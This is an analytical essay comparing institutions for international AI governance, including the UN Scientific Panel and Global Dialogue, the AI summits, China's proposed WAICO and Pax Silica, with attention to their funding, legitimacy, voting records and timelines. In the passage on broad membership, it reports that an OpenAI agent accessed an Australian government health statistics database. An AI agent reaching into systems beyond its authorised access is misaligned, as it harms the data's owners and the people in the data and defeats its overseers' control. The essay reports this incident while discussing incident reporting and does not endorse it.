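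The Panel currently has no technical institute behind it and no share of member states' dues reserved for it. Governments could change this by giving the Panel a few regular-budget posts when they negotiate the 2028 budget, after the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. Five posts would probably help the Panel more than another resolution welcoming its work.

### When donors pay

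Voluntary contributions could fill the gap sooner, but a few donors would probably provide most of the money. The technology envoy's office received $5.27 million between January 2021 and November 2024. The European Union gave $1.79 million of this and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity that funds AI projects, gave $1.5 million, together over 60 percent of the total. No AI company was on the list of donors, although the Assembly's resolution now invites private companies to support the Panel and the Dialogue.

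A donor can influence which reports get written without asking for changes to any of them. Suppose a company offers to fund a thematic brief on AI in hospitals. The members might accept because the subject is important and the money is available, write the brief honestly, and put off one on dangerous capabilities that nobody has offered to fund. Similarly, a donor that pays for travel to the Dialogue can affect who speaks there by choosing which researchers or campaigners to fund.

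Proposed funds would pay for AI training and computing power in poorer countries. Mishra and Manger worry that technology companies could use donations to these funds to gain political influence or privileged access to new markets and talent. They want clear and consistent rules for vetting outside money. Manger works on AI governance at the German foreign ministry, but both wrote in a personal capacity.

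The Assembly's two safeguards, publishing contributions and disclosing members' interests, help outsiders spot a conflict of interest but don't prevent one. The resolution doesn't limit how much a single donor can give, exclude any kind of donor, or require donors to let the Panel choose its subjects. A cap on each donor's share would be simple to write, but with so few donors it might leave the Panel with less money.

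Switzerland has promised that sponsors will not influence the Geneva summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes. The promise is more specific than the UN resolution, but it relies on the Swiss government to police itself. A company could also help pay for a summit where governments ask it for safety commitments. Publishing the sponsors' names and the amounts before the summit would let outsiders judge whether Switzerland kept its promise.

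The Safety Report avoids most of this because the British government supplies so much of its support. But that makes the government by far the report's most important donor, and it has its own interest in how the world sees AI risk and the British safety institute. The main protection against its influence is that Bengio and the writers control the text.

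## Whose acceptance makes a host legitimate?

A host needs legitimacy as well as funding, because governments can pay for a host and still ignore it. A host is legitimate when governments and the public accept its right to do the job. Political scientists often distinguish two grounds for this acceptance, following Fritz Scharpf's *Governing in Europe* (1999). People may accept a decision because they took part in making it, directly or through representatives (input legitimacy), or because it deals with their problem effectively (output legitimacy).

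He was writing about the European Union and its citizens, so the distinction needs care at the UN, where governments hold the seats. India and Tuvalu have one vote each, although India has over 100,000 times as many people. Some governments with a vote have never won a free election. A UN vote therefore shows what governments accept, but it is only a rough guide to what their people would accept.

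The UN is well ahead on participation, since all 193 member states may attend the Global Dialogue, whereas the summits began with 28 countries and the EU. The summits are ahead on results, mainly because of the testing institutes and company pledges that came out of the first two. They also included the leading AI companies, whose representatives could carry out what they promised but were not elected.

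A scientific body needs scientific credibility as well as political legitimacy. Oweke distinguishes the two. Governments give political legitimacy to bodies that respond to their priorities and represent countries like theirs, while scientific credibility depends on sound methods and the freedom to report unwelcome evidence. Too much government involvement damages credibility, but if governments are involved too little, officials can end up with findings they have no use for.

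Governments disagreed about this balance when they appointed the UN Panel's members in February 2026 (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 2026). The EU's representative said that the Panel's excellence and independence would be essential to its legitimacy. The British representative asked the members to publish their procedures, including those for handling differences of opinion. China's representative wanted capacity-building to be a "core issue" in the Panel's work, and Iran's said that developing countries must be heard. The Panel can only partly satisfy all four, because its report is short and its members have limited time.

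### Why supporters want the UN

The argument from fairness is that people who live with a technology's effects should have a say in its rules. Camelli and de Mooij think that if governments leave AI to clubs and markets, the rules will reflect the interests of the few who build it. They cite ITU figures showing that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, and that more than 150 countries have no such centres. In their view, the UN's advantage is "legitimacy through inclusion and universality".

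Some leaders of those companies accept part of this. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He wanted publicly accountable governments to help make those decisions.

Supporters also make the practical argument that governments find it harder to dismiss findings they helped to produce. Ministers can't easily call a warning foreign propaganda if a scientist from one of their own country's universities has signed it. Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the Panel, told UN News that its science was "drawn from every region, and available to every government".

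The practical argument is weaker for this Panel than for the IPCC. Governments approve the IPCC's summary, so a minister who rejects it is rejecting something their own delegation accepted. They only appoint the UN Panel's members, and not all of them supported the appointments. The Panel has two American members, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist from the University of Colorado, but the United States voted against the whole list. Ukraine abstained because of a Russian member, Andrei Neznamov. Its representative said Neznamov had close links with Russian state institutions, including a state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest. Widening the membership to include experts some governments trust can also bring in experts other governments distrust.

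### Why wide membership may not be enough

The opposing case is that the danger comes from the few companies, in two or three countries, that can train the most advanced models. Suppose 190 governments agree on a safety test that every such model must pass, but the United States doesn't sign and its companies don't run the test. Those companies would release the same models on the same day, with the same risk. A much smaller agreement that they did follow would do more to protect people in the countries that weren't invited.

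Supporters of the UN generally do not dispute the facts behind this argument. Rein Tammsaar, who co-chaired the first Global Dialogue, told UN News that the leading developers are "basically concentrated in two countries". Camelli and de Mooij say that technology companies need to be included, and warn that smaller states may end up negotiating with firms whose technical advantages bring political influence.

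Events in September 2026 partly support the opposing case. The United States and China, whose agreement matters most, made a narrow bilateral deal on AI incidents without needing the Global Dialogue or a summit. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) suggests that such deals and coalitions of like-minded states might eventually converge in the UN's universal processes, but nothing obliges the two governments to bring their deal there.

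This objection is weaker than it seems, because countries that build no advanced AI still buy it, and a large enough group of buyers can set conditions of sale, as the EU already does by law. The objection is strongest for rules on how companies train models. It is much weaker for scientific assessment, since a report can be useful to a health ministry in Kenya whether or not anyone in Washington reads it.

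It also isn't an argument for the summits as they are now, since Washington would probably resist a summit text that restricted American companies as much as it would a UN one.

### Two votes, nine months apart

The General Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United States had asked for the recorded vote, which Mexico and the Group of 77 said they regretted. Most American allies voted for the Panel, as did Russia and China, according to AP (2026).

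This was a heavy defeat for the United States, although the 117 states in favour were about 61 percent of the membership and 72 did not vote. It's unclear how many of those 72 had doubts and how many had no delegate present. Six months earlier, under the same president, the United States had let the resolution that created the Panel pass without a vote, so its opposition had hardened or at least become more public.

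The agreement did not last. In November 2026 Russia introduced a draft resolution in the Assembly's Second Committee, where all member states discuss economic questions. The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss the non-military use of AI in development, and it addresses support for the Panel and the Dialogue. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), which relays a report from the Russian news agency TASS, gives 42 abstentions. The full Assembly was due to vote in December.

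| | Panel's members, February 2026 | Russian draft, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| For | 117 | 79 |
| Against | 2 | 57 |
| Abstained | 2 | 47 |
| Did not vote | 72 | 10 |
| Some of those in favour | China, Russia, most American allies | China, Russia, Brazil, India, Mexico |
| Some of those against | United States, Paraguay | United States, Japan, Norway, Paraguay, Switzerland |

After the vote, the Russian diplomat Dmitry Chumakov said that most delegations did not believe the objectors' arguments. But the 79 states that voted in favour were about 41 percent of UN members, and fewer than half of those that took part.

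Many of the objectors did not oppose the UN's work on AI as such. Norway and Switzerland had joined the EU's statement welcoming the Panel in February. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN digital process before the real discussions had begun. Who sponsored the text may also have mattered, since Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea proposed it with Russia.

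The November vote is still a warning for the UN's supporters, because their case depends on the UN being the place where everyone agrees to meet. If a group of states decides the UN's role by outvoting the others, those others remain members but have less reason to accept the result. The British representative made a similar point when he said the vote showed that the text had no consensus.

### What the United States objects to

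American officials have given several reasons for resisting UN governance of AI.

- Competence. At the February vote, the American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid.
- Rivals. She told the Assembly that her government would not give up authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.
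- Procedure. AP reports that she also objected to the "non-transparent way" in which the UN chose the Panel.
- Growth. Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, argued in New Delhi that bureaucracy and centralised control would stop people from benefiting from AI, according to Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*.

The complaint about procedure has some merit, because Guterres alone chose the 40 candidates he put forward after the open call, and the Assembly voted on them as a single list. The fear of authoritarian influence is harder to reconcile with the Panel's first report, which discusses subjects such as government surveillance.

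When Kratsios spoke at the Security Council in September 2026, he said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. The argument about competence should have made the Council an acceptable place for AI, because peace and security are its job. So the United States objects to any international body with authority over AI, and the choice of UN body makes little difference.

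People who make the argument from results expect the UN to have too little effect on AI, while the American government fears that it could have too much. The Panel and the Dialogue have no power to regulate anyone, so for now the fear is about what they might become. Russia's draft probably strengthened that fear.

The United States does offer other countries an alternative. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains. He urged countries to pursue "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). At the Security Council, Kratsios encouraged governments to develop their own expertise and to use international cooperation to share best practices. A country that accepts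 the offer gets access to American technology and some advice on using it, but no formal say over how American companies develop it.

### What China and the Group of 77 want

China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that countries should set up a consensus-based system of global AI governance as soon as possible, with technical standards and emergency response measures, according to CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026), citing Politico. He accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" and said that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. *Why the US shows little interest in global AI governance* (2026), a commentary in the state-run Global Times, contrasts UN-led processes with an American preference for "a small-group system" of close allies.

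China has an obvious interest in choosing the UN, where it often votes with many developing countries, because it has no seat in the G7 or the OECD. A consensus-based system would also let China block anything it disliked. Its stated preference for the UN is therefore good evidence of where it wants governments to talk, but weak evidence that it would accept limits on its own developers. China had not signed the September call to explore an institution for verification when Politico covered it, and it is also promoting a new AI organisation of its own.

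The Group of 77 is the UN's main bloc of developing countries and usually negotiates with China. According to the United Nations, Uruguay's representative, speaking for the group in February, asked for international frameworks that would give developing countries a fair part in deciding how AI is governed. She linked this to better public services, education and health care. During the earlier negotiations on the Panel, the group wanted governments to have more say in nominating the Panel's experts, according to Oweke.

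This position partly reflects developing countries' worry, which Tammsaar described to UN News, that AI is moving so fast they may never catch up. They would see a host that discussed only the dangers of advanced models as working on other countries' problems, however well it did so.

The group's members do not all vote the same way. Brazil and India supported the Russian draft, while Paraguay voted against it, as it had against the Panel. Zambia abstained because, according to its representative, there was no secured funding for developing and least developed countries to take a meaningful part in the second Global Dialogue. This affects the whole case for the UN, because even if every government has a seat in New York, some may not be able to afford to send anyone who knows the subject.

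### What companies want from a host

AI companies' acceptance matters because they hold the models and most of the information about them. At the Security Council, Altman asked for fast, accurate incident reporting and common standards for measuring what advanced models can do, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to evaluate advanced models and verify the results.

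Both men went further than their own government, which opposes a global regulator. But an executive risks little by making such a speech, and asking governments for standards at a UN meeting is different from promising to obey standards that a UN body writes.

The wider industry wants influence in return for taking part. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, told the UN that a successful Dialogue would include industry "on equal footing with governments". This could make the results more practical and companies more willing to follow them. But it would also give companies the same standing as the governments that are supposed to regulate them, most of which have far fewer technical staff than the companies. A host can get much of the benefit by asking companies for evidence and letting governments decide. The Safety Report treats reviewers from AI companies similarly.

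### What 1,500 submissions say about priorities

The consultations before the Geneva session drew more than 1,500 written submissions. According to the UN's account of the results, carried by IT-Online, governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high. A request for the process to continue after July appeared in over 500 submissions, up to a third of the total.

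These figures are weak evidence of public opinion because the respondents chose themselves. As IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes, the UN had issued a call for inputs, which anyone with the time and interest could answer. Organisations that campaign on AI safety had a strong reason to write, while a farmer who might lose or gain a great deal from AI probably never heard about the call. People who wrote to the UN are also likely to want it to carry on.

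The word "safety" is ambiguous too. It can mean keeping chatbots from harming children, preventing accidents in hospitals or keeping control of very capable systems, so a respondent who ranked it first wasn't necessarily thinking about catastrophe. A government that ranked capacity-building first could also easily have ranked safety second.

Despite those limits, the difference between governments' submissions and the others is informative, because governments make the decisions at the UN and most of them represent countries that build no advanced AI. If their submissions reflect what they will negotiate for, the Dialogue will tend to focus on access and skills, even when most other contributors want something else.

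### Does broad membership weaken attention to severe risks?

Wide participation probably does shift attention away from advanced AI when governments have to agree on a common text. The Dialogue's Co-Chairs reported four areas of convergence, and the first two were about development and gaps in access. The summits' declarations also moved away from advanced AI as more countries joined, though the hosts' priorities contributed a lot to that change. Wide agreement can also weaken a text's form. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* calls the switch from a negotiated declaration to consultations the most significant late change to the 2025 resolution.

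It does not seem to stop people at the UN from discussing severe risks. In September 2026 the Panel published its brief on AI agents and loss of control, and Guterres named runaway AI as one of three existential threats. The Center on International Cooperation reports that AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Debate, up from five speeches four years earlier. Many of those speeches were about access, but control and accountability were also prominent.

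In the same month, France, as president of the Security Council, convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which would make AI a matter for the Council. The meeting is a useful exception because the UN's most focused political discussion of severe risk so far took place in one of its least inclusive bodies. The Council has only 15 members, five of which can veto its decisions. The Panel is also small, with 40 experts.

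So the dilution comes mainly from asking every government to agree on priorities, and the UN can avoid some of it by making a small body with a clear mandate responsible for severe risks. That would bring back the complaint about representation, although other states at least vote in the process that selects a small UN body's members, except for the Security Council's five permanent members, who are never elected.

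Supporters of wide membership reply that safety needs wide consent. Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that individual countries cannot contain the risks of advanced AI. Australia's experience supports him. Its prime minister disclosed on the day of the Council meeting that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database. An incident-reporting system limited to the countries where developers are based could have left out the government that was harmed.

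Wide consent may also depend on help with skills and computing power, which most governments put first. A country with no advanced AI industry gains little from promising to report incidents or inspect data centres, so it may agree only if it gets something in return. Such capacity-building can therefore help secure a safety agreement, although it can also distract from one.

The number of governments whose consent is needed for safety depends on the function. Incident reporting works better with every additional country, because an attack can happen anywhere. The same is true of a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, since one country that tolerates it endangers the rest. Limits on training the most advanced models need far fewer governments, but they must include the United States and China. A hundred more signatures would make such limits fairer and perhaps harder to abandon, but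 would not make up for the absence of either country.

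## What problems do existing institutions bring, and do new ones escape them?

Even an existing institution that most governments accept will pass on some of its own problems to any function it takes on. These include rivalry among agencies, decision rules that let a few states cause delay, disputes from other subjects, and reputations that keep some states away. People who want a new organisation for AI often hope to avoid these problems. The best test so far of whether a new organisation can do so is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025 and 38 countries have now signed up to.

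### Rivalry among UN agencies

Several UN bodies work on AI and seek money from some of the same donors. Oweke writes that as donors give less, the agencies fight over mandates, lobby governments to negotiate positions that favour them, and give advice based on self-serving interpretations of the rules. An agency can cite a mandate it has won when asking for money, so disputes over who should run a panel are partly about income.

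This rivalry affected the UN Panel before it existed. According to Oweke, member states did not want to give the Panel's secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. They turned to the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI because it would bring in expertise from more of the UN. They also wanted UN staff to provide only administrative and logistical help and to leave the Panel's procedures and reports to its experts.

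The fourth revision of the draft resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, fits this account. In it, negotiators asked the Secretary-General to use capacities from across the UN system, "including those from the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI", and did not mention the digital office. They also barred UN employees from sitting on the Panel.

But the draft doesn't explain why they left the office out. Oweke negotiated for developing countries, and no other negotiator seems to have published a detailed account of the dispute. The office may also have been left out simply because it was new and had very few staff.

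The working group wasn't neutral either, since the ITU and UNESCO run its secretariat, and the Panel ended up with staff from both agencies and the digital office. This mix stops any one of the three from controlling the Panel, but it also makes the Panel's co-chairs depend on several managers with other priorities. Staff from the United Nations University answered to the Panel on the content of its first report, which is probably a better model for borrowing staff.

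### The argument over the next IPCC reports

At four sessions in a row, from Istanbul in January 2024 to Lima in October 2025, governments in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change failed to agree on when to publish the main reports of its seventh assessment.

The EU and many small island states wanted the reports finished by 2028, when governments will hold the next "global stocktake", a review of their collective progress under the Paris climate agreement. Other governments, including those of China, India and Saudi Arabia, objected that this schedule gave scientists and officials in developing countries too little time to take part and review drafts.

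The IPCC normally works by consensus, so a minority was able to keep the question open. Its rules let governments vote on procedural matters when consensus fails, but governments have been unwilling to do so. The delay therefore comes from habit as well as the written rules. Scientists have started work on the reports anyway, without an agreed date for finishing them.

Much of this dispute comes from outside the IPCC. The stocktake puts pressure on governments to cut emissions faster and on rich countries to pay more. Governments that want more pressure have reason to want new science in time for the stocktake, while those that expect criticism have reason to prefer a later date. The objection about developing countries can still be sincere, because they have long had fewer scientists among the IPCC's authors than rich countries. But governments struggle to settle a scientific body's timetable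 on its merits when the timetable affects a negotiation elsewhere.

A small group of states would find it harder to obstruct the UN Panel. The Panel's members decide what to publish, and the General Assembly can appoint them by majority vote, as it did over American objections. Such a group would have more power over the Panel's funding, because the Assembly's budget committee traditionally tries to decide by consensus.

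The Panel is less well protected from disputes between countries. Ukraine abstained on the list of members because it included a Russian expert, an objection that had much to do with the war. Similar disputes could arise whenever governments choose members, and a UN panel can't easily exclude experts from either side.

### Why a state might stay away from UNESCO, or a Western club

An organisation's reputation can keep a state away even when the rules allow it to take part. In July 2025 the American government announced that it would leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026, for the third time since 1984. The State Department accused UNESCO of promoting divisive social and cultural causes. It also objected to UNESCO admitting Palestine as a member in 2011, which had already led the United States to stop paying its dues, about 22 percent of UNESCO's budget.

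None of these complaints is about AI. But if governments asked UNESCO to run an incident-reporting system, the system would start without the United States, where many of the leading developers have their headquarters. UNESCO could still do useful work, as it did in 2021, when it adopted its recommendation on AI ethics while the United States was also not a member. But the absence of the United States would weaken a reporting system more than a recommendation on ethics.

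Western-led groups put off other governments. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compare China's new organisation with 14 other AI institutions and texts. They note that the founders of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly rich countries, tied it to human rights and shared democratic values. Joining therefore means declaring political alignment with its members, which would be hard for a government like China's. The OECD's limited membership causes a similar problem.

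### What existing institutions offer in return

A host institution's legal status matters mainly when something goes wrong. Under a 1946 convention, the UN can own property, sign contracts and go to court, and experts on UN missions have immunity for what they say or write in the course of that work. Companies in Malaysia sued Param Cumaraswamy, a UN expert on the independence of judges, over comments he made in a magazine interview. In 1999 the International Court of Justice advised that he was immune. AI experts who criticise a named company in a report might need the same protection, which a new organisation would have to negotiate with its host government and other states.

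Existing institutions also have staff who know the procedures. For the Panel, UN staff ran an open call, checked applications and organised an election in the General Assembly, all in a few months. A new organisation would first have to agree on hiring rules and recruit such staff.

Some of the substantive work has also started. Tanner and colleagues report that a workshop on AI testing at the ITU's AI for Good summit in July 2026 built on benchmarking by one of the ITU's standards groups. At the same summit, a Chinese research academy launched an initiative to pool resources for evaluating large AI models. UNESCO has helped dozens of governments assess how ready they are to apply its recommendation on AI ethics. A new body could build on this work from outside, but an existing agency already has the people who did it and the officials who took part.

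Existing contacts with governments also save time. The ITU and UNESCO organise the annual forum of the World Summit on the Information Society with two other UN bodies, so governments already send delegates to discuss digital policy. The founders of the AI for Good Global Commission also had a model in the broadband commission that the ITU and UNESCO had set up earlier. Government contacts are most useful for a function close to an agency's usual subject. They would help the ITU much more with technical standards than with a report on biological weapons.

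How many of an institution's problems a new function inherits also depends on the function's own rules. Governments put the Panel in the UN but kept UN staff away from the content and did not let any government edit the reports. They could set similar rules for a standards or incident-reporting function at an existing agency, but those rules couldn't change the US government's opinion of a host such as UNESCO.

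### China's proposal for a new organisation

Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, together with a 13-point plan for AI governance. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea later that year at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders, in a session the United States skipped. But before the signing ceremony a year later, no country had formally announced that it would join, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*.

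At the ceremony on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement. According to Reuters, they included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the Chinese broadcaster CCTV: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. The total has since reached 38, about a fifth of the UN's membership.

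WAICO is separate from the UN. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its headquarters will be in Shanghai, and it is open to all countries.

The organisers do not present WAICO as a rival to the UN. In Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, they support a central role for the UN in global governance, back both the Panel and the Global Dialogue, and say that WAICO will keep in touch with other international organisations and look for suitable ways to cooperate. According to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, Guterres attended the conference and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi announced in 2023. His friendly remark doesn't settle how the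 UN and WAICO would divide their work.

#### Development first, risk second

WAICO's main purpose is to help countries that have fallen behind on AI. Its functions include harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from the RCC, a regional communications body to which six of WAICO's founders belong. According to the Russian site Klerk.ru, WAICO will also help countries exchange technology, coordinate their national strategies and run joint research and education projects.

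Some of this bears on risk, since the founders want to promote safe and trustworthy AI, and common standards could include safety tests. But the published functions don't include scientific assessments of severe risks, an incident-reporting system or inspections of models.

The Chinese organisers said more about the dangers of AI in their conference statement. They wanted AI to stay under human control, and they asked leading companies to develop it prudently and put guardrails on their models. They also called for clear limits on what AI agents can decide and ways to trace their behaviour. They proposed worldwide emergency response mechanisms for misuse by terrorists and organised criminals. But they made these proposals for global AI governance as a whole and did not assign them to WAICO.

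Guey and colleagues find the same emphasis. They scored each institution or text by adding its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO scored +2, the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue together 0, the Bletchley summit −1 and the EU's AI Act −2.

The scores are useful as a rough guide, but the method has flaws. It treats safety as the opposite of development, so an institution that gave both its full attention, and little to anything else, would score 0. WAICO's scores are also based on its founding statement, while those of several other institutions are based on negotiated legal texts, which tend to be more specific. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, though they acknowledge WAICO's weaknesses.

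#### Where WAICO stood in November 2026

In June, before the signing, Guey and colleagues found that WAICO had only one of five basic features: a published charter, permanent staff, its own funding, voting rules and a settled list of members. The UN Panel and Dialogue had three, and the OECD's AI principles had four. The researchers wrote that nobody had yet defined who would pay for WAICO or who would make its decisions. The signing has since given it a founding agreement and a list of signatories.

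China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua. Three days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, quoted by Yicai, said China was the first country to ratify it and was still working to make the organisation operational. The Russian government then accepted the agreement, Vesti reported on 18 November.

It is less clear whether the agreement is in force. Klerk.ru says in one place that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, and in another that the Russian decree accepting it took effect that day. The date seems more likely to be the decree's, since China, the first country to ratify, had done so less than three weeks earlier. Either way, WAICO has not yet done any work that outsiders could judge.

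### Do a founder's politics replace inherited baggage?

WAICO, a new institution, does not escape the problem of political distrust. China proposed it, will host it, keeps the official copy of the agreement and was the first to ratify, so a government that distrusts China has good reason to distrust the organisation. These reports name neither the United States nor any EU country among the founders. American officials object to UN bodies partly because authoritarian governments might influence them, and they would have an even stronger objection to WAICO, which will be based in Shanghai.

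This may be partly deliberate. Guey and colleagues interpret WAICO as an example of "competitive regime creation", in which dissatisfied states build a new institution to challenge the rules of older ones. An organisation built for that purpose is part of a dispute from the start.

In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a partnership on technology supply chains coordinated by the State Department. By the end of June 2026 it had 24 signatories, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU. Its non-binding declaration let it grow faster than a treaty organisation could. But like China's WAICO, it is based in its founder's country and serves that country's aims.

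Still, some governments join both sides. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July. Its president attended the Shanghai conference and praised China's leadership. A country that wants chips from one power and training or software from the other gives up little by joining both, at least until one of them asks it to choose.

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, another organisation that China proposed and hosts, also suggests that a founder's politics needn't decide who joins. The American government discouraged its allies from joining, but Britain applied in March 2015, and Germany, France and Italy soon followed. The bank had 57 founding members, though not the United States or Japan. However, its members could expect loans and contracts for their companies, an advantage that WAICO may lack.

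New organisations are less able to escape rivalry between agencies, because each one adds a competitor. The ITU and several other bodies already write AI standards. If WAICO's members agree on different ones, a company that sells AI in Brazil and Germany might have to meet both sets. WAICO could avoid this by adopting existing standards, but it would then have less reason to work on standards at all.

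The strongest case for a new organisation is that its founders can choose better decision rules. The High Seas Treaty, an agreement on marine life beyond national waters, doesn't let a few governments block every decision. If members can't reach consensus on where to put the secretariat, they will decide by secret ballot with a two-thirds majority, according to allAfrica's *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP*. Rules on sharing the benefits from marine genetic resources need a three-quarters majority.

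Voting rules can also lock in a founder's power. China has a little over a quarter of the votes at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, enough to block the major decisions that need a three-quarters majority. That is understandable in a bank where China supplied the most money. In an organisation meant to check AI developers, a similar share of votes would let a country with some of the leading developers stop the checks.

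### How long new organisations take

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank took two years and eight months to go from Xi Jinping's proposal to its first loans, which is fast for a treaty organisation. China wanted the bank enough to fund a large share of it, and the founders could borrow much of the design from older development banks.

The High Seas Treaty has taken far longer. The General Assembly decided in June 2015 to develop it, and governments could sign it from September 2023. It entered into force on 17 January 2026, 120 days after the 60th ratification, according to the High Seas Alliance's *High Seas Treaty Ratification Tracker*. Its members will hold their first conference in January 2027, where they are due to set up the secretariat. By then, the treaty will have gone more than three years since its first signatures without permanent staff of its own.

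| Body | Proposal or decision to start | Signature | Entry into force | First work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank | October 2013 | June 2015 | December 2015 | First loans, June 2016 |
| High Seas Treaty | June 2015 | From September 2023 | January 2026 | First conference planned for January 2027 |
| WAICO | July 2025 | July 2026 | Unclear | None yet |
| UN Panel | September 2024 | None needed | Resolution of August 2025 | Preliminary report, July 2026 |

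The UN Panel took 21 months from the Global Digital Compact to its first report, less time than the bank took. But the panel needed no capital or ratifications, so its speed isn't due only to using the UN. WAICO reached a signed agreement in just under a year, faster than either treaty in the table. It could plausibly begin some training or research projects in 2027 if China pays for them.

An organisation with power over AI developers would probably take longer to set up than WAICO, because governments would have to agree on what it could demand of them. The High Seas Treaty may be a better guide to the timing than the bank, since it also limits what states and companies can do. But governments might move faster after a serious AI incident, and they could have a temporary team start some of the work while they wait for ratifications.

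The first meetings matter because early procedural choices tend to last. The allAfrica article cites the World Trade Organization's "Green Room" meetings, where a few major economies negotiated important texts before showing them to everyone else. In 1999 African ministers protested the lack of transparency and refused to join the consensus, and the trade talks in Seattle collapsed.

Members of the High Seas Treaty face some of these choices now. China, Chile and Belgium have all bid to host the secretariat and are courting African governments, which hold about a fifth of the votes. In the preparatory talks, governments also did not agree whether to elect the treaty's scientific body at the first conference. If they don't elect it then, the election may have to wait until the second.

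## Should the functions be split across bodies?

By late 2026, governments had spread the work on AI risk across the UN, the summits, the OECD and several smaller groups, without planning the division together. Researchers were debating whether to centralise such work before most of these forums existed. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) use the history of trade, environmental and other agreements to compare one central organisation with many separate ones. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree. For example, trade is fairly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while hundreds of treaties cover the environment.

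### What history suggests about one organisation or many

A central organisation usually has more political weight. The WTO's rules are so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaching them. When several bodies cover the same subject, they can work against each other for years. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer, encouraged companies to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took nearly three decades to correct this.

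One organisation is also cheaper to run, because it needs only one secretariat and one team of machine-learning specialists, who are scarce and expensive. Following its work costs less too, which most helps poorer countries and campaign groups that struggle to send people to every meeting. Zambia has already raised this problem about a single forum, the second Global Dialogue.

Historically, smaller groups have reached agreement faster. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 percent. The Uruguay Round of trade talks, begun in 1986, took 125 parties 91 months to agree on a cut of 38 percent. The comparison is a little unfair, since the later talks also covered services and intellectual property and created the WTO. But Cihon and colleagues give two more reasons to expect slow talks on AI. A few states have far more at stake than the rest, and companies know much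 more about the technology than most governments do.

A central organisation can also break or become useless when circumstances change. Lobbyists need to win over only one body. If it fails publicly, governments may be reluctant to try again, and if it survives without achieving much, it can block a better replacement. Cihon and colleagues warn that a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They suggest expiry dates, regular renegotiation and a modular structure, so that governments can change one part without reopening the rest. The General Assembly's arrangements are somewhat similar, since the UN Panel's members serve three-year terms and the Global Dialogue has only two authorised sessions.

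A central body will probably also have to either restrict its membership to keep strong powers or give up those powers to attract wide participation. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement, for example, kept its legal obligations weak so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States later left anyway.

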